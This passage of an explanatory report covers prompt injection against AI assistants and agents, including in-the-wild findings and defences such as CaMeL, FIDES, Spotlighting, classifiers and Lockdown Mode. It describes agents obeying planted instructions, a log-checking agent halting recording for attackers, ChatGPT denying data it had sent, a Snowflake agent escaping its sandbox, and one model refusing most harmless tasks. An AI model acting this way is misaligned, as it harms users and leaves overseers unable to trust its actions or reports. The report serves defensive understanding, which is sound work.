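| ZombieAgent | Connectors and memory | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | None reported by Radware |
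| Atlas launch demonstrations | Browsing | Public from October 2025 | General safeguards; no separate fixes announced in OpenAI's December post | Not established |
| Atlas resignation letter | Browsing | Found by OpenAI | By 22 December 2025 | None reported by OpenAI |
| DNS channel | Code tool | Before 20 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | Unknown, according to Infosecurity Magazine |
| Fake warnings in summaries | Browsing | By about June 2026 | Unclear, according to Mehr News | None reported by Mehr News |
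| Channel between accounts | Code tool, with connectors | Public in September 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | Not established |
| Shared-link flaw | Shared conversations | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | None reported; researchers used only their own accounts |

OpenAI fixed the shared-link flaw in eight days, but took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and nearly 12 to fix ZombieAgent. It had rated the shared-link flaw critical, which may explain some of the difference. That flaw was probably also simpler to fix, because the developers had to correct one faulty component. For ZombieAgent, they had to decide which links ChatGPT should still open when a user asks it to handle their mail.

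## Have criminals used prompt injection against real users, and how would anyone know?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, on accounts they controlled. Their demonstrations prove that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it against real users. An injection on a public web page is evidence that somebody put it where an assistant might read it. If one turns up in an employee's inbox, somebody has tried it on a real target. Harm is harder to confirm, because an investigator also has to establish that the assistant followed the injected instructions and that someone was harmed as a result.

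Suppose Ana's company finds the stranger's email asking how large its biggest discount is. The email proves the attempt, but the company would also need a record of the assistant sending out the figure to prove the theft.

By December 2026, researchers and companies had found thousands of planted instructions and several attempts to attack real targets. None of their reports confirms harm, and the closest is a security vendor's story about a company it did not name.

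### Injections on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of injections on web pages. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed every match, in groups or one by one. Among 1.2 billion pages, they found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

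The researchers found about 3,300 more through two services that scan internet-connected servers, then sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
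| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Website operators had planted 78% of the injections on their own sites, and the main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. The most common injection was a request for random numbers. Of the 13 injections aimed at obtaining data, nine targeted the model's system prompt and only four targeted other secrets.

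Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow injected instructions by asking 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 different injections. They presented each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 attempts, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 8% of attempts when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Closed commercial models did so in five of 800 attempts. The models could only write summaries, so the test did not measure harm.

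Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and these were cruder than the attacks researchers had published in 2025. Most of the malicious injections looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

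Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a more alarming account in March 2026. It reported that attackers were actively using web injections, and it classed 14.2% of those it had detected as attempts to destroy data. It described 12 cases but did not state how many it had detected in total. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, only 157 injections, about 1%, contained destructive commands. The two groups used different sources and categories, which may explain some of the gap.

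Unit 42 also rated an injection's severity by the instructions it contained, because it had little information about which injections worked. It therefore rated a hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database as critical, even if no system capable of doing so had ever read it.

The surveys' findings can't simply be added together. Unit 42 found a page with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The security company Forcepoint also reported a request for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. The two companies may well have found the same text. Forcepoint considered the request ready for immediate use because it specified the amount and every step, but that doesn't show that an agent paid.

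Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their collection, but much of that was harmless or defensive, so reuse alone does not show that attackers are organised.

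Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email contained no such phrase, so these searches would probably have missed similar text on a web page. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Common Crawl's archive also contains no private email. The surveys are therefore good evidence that crude injections are common and rarely work, but they reveal much less about skilled attackers.

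### Attempts on real targets

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing message aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. The message had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a request for login details. It also contained hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary present the email as genuine or urgent. The message came from a public-sector domain and gave the same address as sender and recipient, which helped it get past filters that check a sender's reputation.

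The hidden text resembles the false Gmail warning that Figueroa described in 2025. In both cases, the attacker wants the assistant to present a false claim as true, which does not require it to leak any data. Barracuda's sample is better evidence of criminal use because it came from a phishing campaign rather than a researcher's test. However, Barracuda did not disclose the campaign's size, and Mascellino does not report that any assistant followed the hidden instructions. Even if someone had opened the attachment, it would be hard to tell whether the summary or the email itself had persuaded them.

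Other attackers have targeted automated reviewers. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for military glasses in which the seller hid 24 injections, all meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such injections fooling an ad checker in actual use. Zscaler, another security company, documented a payment scam disguised as software documentation and a site impersonating a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers had pushed both sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. This is more effort than a prank usually takes, but it does not show that any agent paid.

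A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 put a prompt injection about nuclear weapons in the code of its malware, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The injection targeted AI tools that defenders might use to examine the code. It was presumably meant to exploit the model's safety training by making it refuse to continue. The injection's presence in the malware proves that the group tried to disrupt AI analysis, but not that it succeeded.

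### Tools and talk among criminals

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. Such tools are evidence that criminals are interested and perhaps that a market exists, but not that anyone has fallen victim to them.

The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, rose by 67%. That figure combines all three subjects, and agents and the protocol have many uses besides injection. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters.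 Criminals therefore seemed more interested in getting a model to work for them than in hijacking someone else's.

Some of the tools that worry security companies are more like ordinary malware than a stranger's email to Ana, because a user has to install them. In July 2026, ESET reported that it had examined 900,000 "skills", small add-ons for AI agents, in public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000 over six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. Some could override the user's instructions, while others stole data or downloaded malware.

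Google suggests that criminals had not done more with prompt injection because it used to be difficult and the AI systems they could hijack often couldn't reliably carry out malicious actions. Ordinary phishing was presumably a better use of their time. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

### Companies that plant instructions

The best-documented injections aimed at ordinary users come from businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant through a link that contains a prompt, as in Reprompt and CoSnitch. The visitor expects a summary, but the prompt also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If Ana clicks such a button on a chair supplier's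 website and her assistant saves the instruction, it may favour that supplier when she asks about office furniture months later.

Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. It found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools made the technique easy to use. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently by mistaking prompts for companies. Microsoft's figures show that companies tried this on their own visitors, but they don't count clicks, saved memories or altered recommendations, so they don't show how often the attempts worked.

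Recommendation poisoning may be deceptive without being a crime, and its effects would be easy to miss. Ana buys chairs that might have been the best choice anyway, with no strange message or missing file to alert her.

On 1 December 2026, a Chinese developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which lets people manage cloud services by typing commands, had returned instructions to the AI agent using it. After about an hour of normal use, some of his requests produced 7,153 bytes of text instead of the usual answer. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained instructions for the agent to collect the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the agent's model and task, and the instructions it was working under, and send them to an address given in the text.

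The developer checked whether someone had tampered with his connection. The replies carried a valid Alibaba certificate, and he found nothing on his Mac that could have rewritten them. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that he got the same text from a different program if it identified itself exactly as Alibaba's tool, but not when he changed the version number it gave. These tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

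However, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the prompt. It said a high rate of requests from an AI agent had triggered a defence against abuse, but this does not explain why a single request could also trigger the prompt. The company said it would use the information only for security. It promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending such messages as prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had. Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any.

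This is a confirmed attempt on a real user's agent, and the sender acknowledged it, which is rare. The text arrived through a supplier's official tool, so avoiding unfamiliar websites and emails would not have helped.

### A vendor's story about an agent that obeyed

Adrien Merveille, a technical director at Check Point, told the French technology site Clubic about a company that used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Every request to a website includes technical fields, a few of which accept free text. Merveille said attackers used one of these fields to ask the agent to stop recording activity from their address for ten minutes. The agent complied, the attack went unnoticed, and another hidden message returned the agent to normal.

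If this happened as Merveille described it, an agent followed a criminal's instructions and a company suffered as a result. The mechanism is plausible, but Merveille did not identify the company, the product or the date, and Clubic published no corroborating evidence, so nobody outside the company can check the anecdote. Check Point also sells protection against such attacks.

### What "no known exploitation" means

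When vendors and researchers disclose a flaw, they often add that they know of no exploitation. They seldom explain whether this means that someone searched the relevant records and found nothing, or only that no victim has complained. It also matters who made the statement. Varonis, for example, saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch, but it could not inspect Microsoft's internal records.

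The evidence of a single attack is usually split between several parties:

| Record | Who normally holds it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The planted email or file | The customer, unless someone has deleted it | An attempt |
| The text the assistant read and the tools it used | The assistant's vendor | Whether the assistant retrieved the instruction and obeyed it |
| Web requests from employees' browsers | The customer, if it monitors them | Data leaving through an image or link |
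| Web requests from the assistant's own servers | The vendor | Data leaving as it did in ShadowLeak |
| Requests received by the attacker's server | The attacker | Exactly what arrived |

Business customers can often get an audit log, which may list an employee's conversations with the assistant and the files it opened. But a log entry showing that Copilot opened a price file looks much the same whether the employee or a stranger's email prompted it. Someone would have to suspect an attack before comparing the entry with the employee's request. Some attacks leave traces that users can find themselves, such as a strange calendar event or saved memory. Users with consumer accounts may have little other evidence.

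The assistant's own account of what it did is not reliable. In Check Point's test of the DNS channel, ChatGPT denied sending out data that it had just sent. The security company PromptArmor found something similar in Cortex Code, a coding agent made by the data company Snowflake. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Snowflake обошел собственную защиту, вышел за пределы контролируемой среды* reports that the main agent warned the user against running a malicious instruction that a second agent, working under the first, had already run.

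How much a clean search proves depends on how many attacks the search would catch. Suppose that a vendor's records would reveal any one attack with a probability of 0.2, a figure invented for illustration. If there had been *n* attacks, independent of one another, the chance of finding none of them would be:

*(1 − 0.2)ⁿ*

The chance that a search misses every attack is 80% for one attack, about 11% for ten, and almost zero for 50. A search that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against a large campaign but very weak evidence against one careful theft. These figures also assume that the search detects or misses each attack independently. If all 50 attacks used a route that the vendor did not log, the search would miss every one.

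Investigators may also blame the wrong cause. If an attacker uses Copilot to steal a password from an email, the company will find a login with the right password and may conclude that an employee fell for ordinary phishing. Even so, if criminals had been stealing data through these assistants on a large scale, some victims or vendors would probably have noticed. The lack of public cases is consistent with occasional use or none, and the available records aren't enough to tell which.

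### Fixes that customers cannot inspect

When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did with Copilot, every customer gets the fix at once. But customers have no version number to check, and researchers can't compare the old software with the new. A company that wants to know whether it was exposed in a given month has to rely on the vendor's account of what changed and when.

Attacks are easier to trace in software that customers install. PromptArmor reported the Cortex Code flaw on 5 February 2026, Snowflake confirmed it a week later, and a fixed version was available on 28 February. The program updated itself the next time someone started it, so anyone who had not restarted it was still vulnerable after the fix. But a company could look for computers that still had the old version and examine what the agent had done on them.

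CVEs were designed for software that customers have to update, and they don't suit server-side fixes well. A vendor authorised to issue CVE numbers can reserve one when it starts work on a flaw and publish the details later. Until then, a lookup shows only that the number is reserved. Vendors may hold back the details to agree a publication date with the researchers or because a related product still needs fixing, and sometimes the paperwork is late. Customers need the record quickly if they have to install a patch, but there is less pressure to publish it after a server-side fix. Two of the three ReLeak records were still missing in early December, weeks after Microsoft had made the fixes.

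Some server-side flaws never get a CVE number. In June 2024, Microsoft adopted a policy of issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act, which helps explain why most of the Copilot attacks have them. SafeBreach listed no CVE for its notification attack on Gemini. CVE counts therefore partly reflect each company's disclosure habits, and a company with more CVEs may just be more open about its flaws.

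### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

Companies seem to decide whether a successful injection is a security flaw based on its consequences. They usually fix one that sends someone's private data to an outsider or takes an action in their account, and often give it a severity score. They may not do so for one that only changes what the assistant writes. Google classed some of HiddenLayer's results in Gemini for Workspace as intended behaviour, although they included misleading text that an outsider had planted.

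OpenAI made the same distinction with Rehberger's memory attack. It blocked the channel that sent data out, which resembled an ordinary software flaw, but web pages could still plant memories.

Bug bounties reinforce this division. When Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program for outside researchers in October 2025, it offered rewards for attacks that act in another person's account or extract their data, but not for jailbreaks and other problems with content. The distinction is reasonable, because a company can't pay for every odd sentence a chatbot produces. But it gives researchers more reason to look for dramatic ways to extract data than to report subtle bias in a chatbot's answers.

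Microsoft's own security researchers found the "Summarize with AI" prompts used for recommendation poisoning. An outsider who had found them first might have struggled to get paid for reporting them, because a planted preference for one supplier extracts no data and the assistant saves it with a memory feature that is working as designed.

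## What does each safeguard against prompt injection stop, and where does it fail?

Fixing a reported flaw stops only the attacks that rely on it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also use general safeguards, which should work against attacks that nobody has reported yet. Some make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, or are meant to catch the instructions before the model reads them. Others limit the damage when the model follows them anyway.

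*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that training, marking and filtering all rely on what a model has learned, so they make an attack less likely without ruling it out. Software outside the model can enforce a rule whatever the model does, but someone has to write a rule that covers the attack.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training OpenAI's models to rank instructions by source and, when two conflict, follow the more privileged one. They compared language models to a computer that gives every program, including a stranger's, full access to its files and devices. On an ordinary computer, only the core of the operating system has that access, and it controls what other programs can reach.

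*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises how they did this. They generated artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first with sample answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a typical conflict, the model might be asked to summarise an email that contains an instruction to write a poem, and the right answer is the summary.

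The same 2026 paper finds gaps in the published methods. None trains more than three or four levels or tests every pair of levels against each other. Nor does any penalise a serious violation, such as letting a web page override a safety rule, more than a trivial one, such as letting the page change the model's tone. Companies may have better unpublished methods.

A ranking of instructions helps only if the model detects a conflict between them. The EchoLeak email looked like office procedure, and a model could follow it while also answering the employee's question, so it might not detect a conflict.

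### Training on known attacks

Companies also train models on examples of injections, as OpenAI did with its Atlas agent after finding the attack that made it send a resignation letter. Newer models seem much harder to hijack. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 949 test cases containing injections, with no defence outside the model. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

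Training is probably a large part of the reason, although the test did not isolate its effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general immunity, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and attackers can adapt.

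Training can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no injection. The researchers suspect that it recognised features of a well-known security test, in which case it would refuse less often in a real office. Even so, a company that trains a model to resist injections has to check that the model still completes legitimate tasks.

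### Marking text that came from outside

Microsoft's Spotlighting changes the untrusted text instead of the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the text, marking repeats a marker throughout it, and encoding rewrites all of it in a code such as Base64. The developer's instructions explain the change and tell the model not to follow any instructions in that text. Spotlighting is meant to give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from.

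Spotlighting needs no training and no second model, but its encoding variant requires a model that can read the code accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 in the 2023 jailbreak tests, so a model like that would summarise an encoded email badly.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of this safeguard that Google tried on Gemini. Software inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and the system prompt contained a warning about text marked this way. Gemini became less likely to follow injected instructions, and its summaries stayed mostly as good as before.

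But Google's further experiments pointed to a different explanation from Microsoft's, that the tokens worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, which made Gemini less likely to read them as instructions. Google therefore expected the method to work poorly in some languages. If this explanation is right, Spotlighting may also depend more on an attack's exact wording than its designers hoped, and an attacker could look for wording that still works when tokens break it up.

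Peters-Gill and colleagues mention an even simpler method, called sandwiching, in which the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. It has the same basic limit, because the reminder is just more text in the context, which the model may or may not act on.

### Injection classifiers and false alarms

An injection classifier, such as Prompt Shields, which Microsoft offers to developers, gives incoming text a risk score, and the application blocks text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary mail. Jailbreak classifiers are separate, although one product may include both.

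Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when the false alarm rate is low. As an example with invented figures, suppose Ana's company receives 50,000 emails a day, ten of which contain an injection.

| Threshold | Injections caught | Injections missed | Ordinary emails blocked | Share of blocked emails that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 90% of attacks, flags 1% of ordinary mail | 9 | 1 | About 500 | 1.8% |
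| High: catches 60% of attacks, flags 0.1% of ordinary mail | 6 | 4 | About 50 | 11% |

With the low threshold, the assistant would leave hundreds of genuine emails out of people's summaries every day and staff would soon complain, while the high threshold lets four attacks through. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so a company needs a classifier that better separates attacks from genuine email. That is very hard when an attack reads like office work.

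Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even a 99% detection rate is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. He notes that nobody would accept a defence against SQL injection that failed one time in a hundred. That is a fair standard for a classifier used alone. If other safeguards limit what a missed attack can do, a 99% filter is well worth having, and it also stops the crude injections that make up most of those on the public web.

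A classifier can also fail because it inspects text in a different form from the one the model acts on. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported that encrypted instructions escaped inspection and made xAI's chatbot Grok leak users' data.

Some newer filters edit the text instead of blocking it. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe DataFilter, a separate model that receives both the user's request and the untrusted text, removes planted instructions and keeps the rest. If it removes harmless text by mistake, Ana loses a sentence rather than a whole email. It can also compare the email with her request, which a classifier that scans incoming mail doesn't have. But DataFilter still relies on a model's judgement, so an attacker may be able to mislead it.

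### Asking the user to approve an action

An assistant can ask the user for permission before taking an important action. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor reads information on its own but needs approval for other operations (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). If a planted instruction makes the assistant try to send a file to a stranger, the user can refuse.

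Asking users to approve actions works only while they read what they approve. Someone who gets dozens of harmless requests a day will start to accept them automatically, which is known as approval fatigue. Willison points out that this can happen to careful people too. The security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from a long flight. An attacker may also present the user with a misleading question, as Yair did with Gemini's voice assistant.

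OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends that an approval request include the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Ana might well accept "Use Outlook?" without thinking, but she would be more likely to stop at a request to send the price file to an address outside the company.

Approval also covers only actions that a developer has classed as risky. The ShadowLeak attack sent data out through the kind of web request that Deep Research makes constantly. Having to approve every such request would make the product nearly unusable.

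### Least privilege and sensitivity labels

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. If Ana's assistant can read her calendar but not the price file, no email can make it reveal the company's discounts. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it limits the damage from ordinary mistakes too. But the assistant can do less, and somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs.

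Permissions usually cover systems and files, which can be too coarse. In OpenAI's example, an agent processing invoices discovers that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent has permission to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit, but renewing the subscription would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends tying permissions to the task, using credentials that expire quickly, and requiring separate approval for a new commitment.

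Least privilege can't protect data that the task requires. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. A company has to restrict both what the agent reads and where it can send data.

Companies that use Copilot can attach sensitivity labels to confidential data. Unlike ordinary permissions, these labels can protect a document even when an employee has permission to open it. But they don't protect unlabelled files, and they depend on every part of the product enforcing them. Copilot failed to enforce them for labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts.

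### Lockdown Mode

A vendor can also switch off the features that attackers use to get data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting in February for business, education and healthcare customers. OpenAI made it available for personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so it sends no live requests to outside sites. The setting also limits or turns off Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads, live connectors and images in answers. Nearly every ChatGPT attack described so far used at least one of these features.

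OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. The mode removes many of the capabilities that chatbots have gained since 2022. Businesses can keep particular apps, and particular actions within those apps, available to staff. This makes the mode more practical, but each exception may reopen a route that the mode had closed.

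The mode mainly protects against data theft. An instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a false summary. OpenAI has also patched a bypass that exposed chat histories, so even a fixed restriction needs testing.

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant Codex to warn people who leave them on. The label does not itself block attacks. OpenAI says the label marks risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and that it will remove the label from a feature once those safeguards are good enough.

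### Separating the planner from the reader

With all these safeguards, one model still reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". For example, suppose Ana asks an assistant to send her colleague Marta the file Marta requested at yesterday's meeting. The meeting notes contain Marta's address and the file's name, but an attacker has added text to them.

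The privileged model receives Ana's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_notes("yesterday's meeting")
address = ask_reader("What is Marta's email address?", notes)
name    = ask_reader("Which file did Marta ask for?", notes)
file    = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
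```

The privileged model finishes writing the program before any software opens the notes. If the attacker has put an instruction in them to forward Ana's whole mailbox, the model never reads it and so can't add that step.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, now runs the program line by line. When it opens the notes, it attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it. CaMeL's term for these tags is "capabilities", according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). They do a similar job to those in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

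The interpreter then passes the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Marta's address. This model reads the attacker's text. It can't send anything, but it might return the attacker's address as Marta's. The interpreter would then follow the plan Ana wanted but send the file to the attacker. Willison acknowledges that his original design didn't prevent this.

CaMeL handles this with the tags. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter gives it the notes' tags. The interpreter then fetches the file, which has its own tags. Before running the last line, it calls a security policy, which is a small program that checks the tool, the recipient, the attachment and all their tags. The policy then allows or blocks the action. A sensible policy might allow the email if Ana supplied the address herself, or if the recipient already has permission to read the file. The attacker's address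 meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or requires Ana's approval.

Even if nobody has tampered with the notes, Marta's real address comes from an untrusted document, and the email goes through only because she has permission to read the file. Under a stricter policy that accepted only addresses from Ana or the company directory, Ana might get an unnecessary approval request. Willison worries about this part of CaMeL because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and too many requests bring back approval fatigue.

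### What CaMeL cannot block

The attacker might change the file's name instead of the address. If Marta isn't allowed to read the substituted file, the policy can stop the email. But if she is, sending it breaks no rule, and she receives the wrong document. Likewise, if Ana had asked for a summary of the notes, the quarantined model could return a false one. CaMeL controls where data goes and which actions the assistant takes, but it doesn't check whether the data is true.

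Some requests let a document decide what the assistant does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool instruction the file contained, which restored the danger CaMeL was designed to remove. This happened only with the policies switched off. The original CaMeL paper had excluded a similar case, a payment directed by a document, from the attacks it tried to prevent. Garby and colleagues found that four separate systems had trouble with the same few cases, and concluded that such cases are a limit of the whole approach. When the user wants a document to decide, the system cannot use tags to detect a wrong decision.

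When Garby and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category of attack succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5, compared with none when the policies were on. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, but only 0.2% of attacks succeeded. This is probably because most of the attacks in Peters-Gill's test needed an extra step, which a fixed plan prevents, while those in Garby's test altered data within the existing steps.

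An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the assistant takes, which researchers call branch steering. If the program contains one action for an overdue invoice and another for a paid one, a false date in the invoice can select the wrong action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch steering is hard to prevent in agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The paper's extra checks could not easily separate fake cookie banners from real ones without raising false alarms on ordinary pages.

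According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the interpreter can wrongly leave a value marked as trusted when untrusted data determined whether the program changed that value. Developers could fix this with stricter tracking, but a particular version of the software may not provide the guarantee that the design does.

### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

CaMeL's results on ordinary tasks vary widely between tests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test required changes to CaMeL's published code, which may have lowered its score.

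Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original CaMeL, got better results on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Compared with no such protection, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. But they used no policies, so their figures don't account for tasks that a policy would have blocked. They also had to add a full description of each tool's output, because the planner must write code to handle output it hasn't seen.

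Most of the lost tasks failed for a related reason. The planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If Ana asks the assistant to deal with whatever is urgent in her inbox, the right steps depend on the emails. An ordinary assistant can read them before deciding what to do, but CaMeL can follow only the paths its planner anticipated. Stronger models write better plans, so the number of lost tasks should keep falling, but requests like Ana's will probably remain difficult.

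CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents without effect. Then the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the summary to an outsider.

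The text lost the record of its source when it crossed that boundary. Passing outside data separately from the request restored that record and stopped every attack in the tests, but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. The problem matters for products like Gemini, in which one model has long coordinated several specialised agents.

### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system that Microsoft's researchers built on similar principles. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and anything derived from several sources can go only to people who may read all of them:

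*readers(summary of x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

If Ana, Marta and Piotr may read the meeting notes, and Ana, Marta and Lena may read the price file, then only Ana and Marta may read a summary of both.

Developers can then enforce two rules. An important action may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents. Under the second rule, an injection can still make the assistant send a message, but only to people who could already read the data.

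FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in that its planner works step by step instead of needing a complete plan at the start. The system hides untrusted data from the planner behind a label such as "email 1". If the planner can't continue without reading the email, it may do so, but from then on the system treats its decisions as untrusted and restricts its actions. FIDES could therefore read Ana's urgent emails and explain them to her, though it might need her approval before acting on them.

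FIDES also takes into account how much information an answer can contain. A quarantined model might read an email and return only yes or no. That single bit can't contain a new instruction, so a company may let it influence an action. But if the question is whether to pay an invoice, an attacker who can change the answer to yes can still trigger the payment.

FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo with suitable rules but not without them, which matches what Garby and colleagues found for CaMeL. With the rules on, it completed 8% more tasks than a simpler planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. FIDES does not prevent every leak, because someone who can observe the assistant's actions may learn a little from which ones it takes and in what order, much as ZombieAgent's attacker read data from a sequence of web requests.

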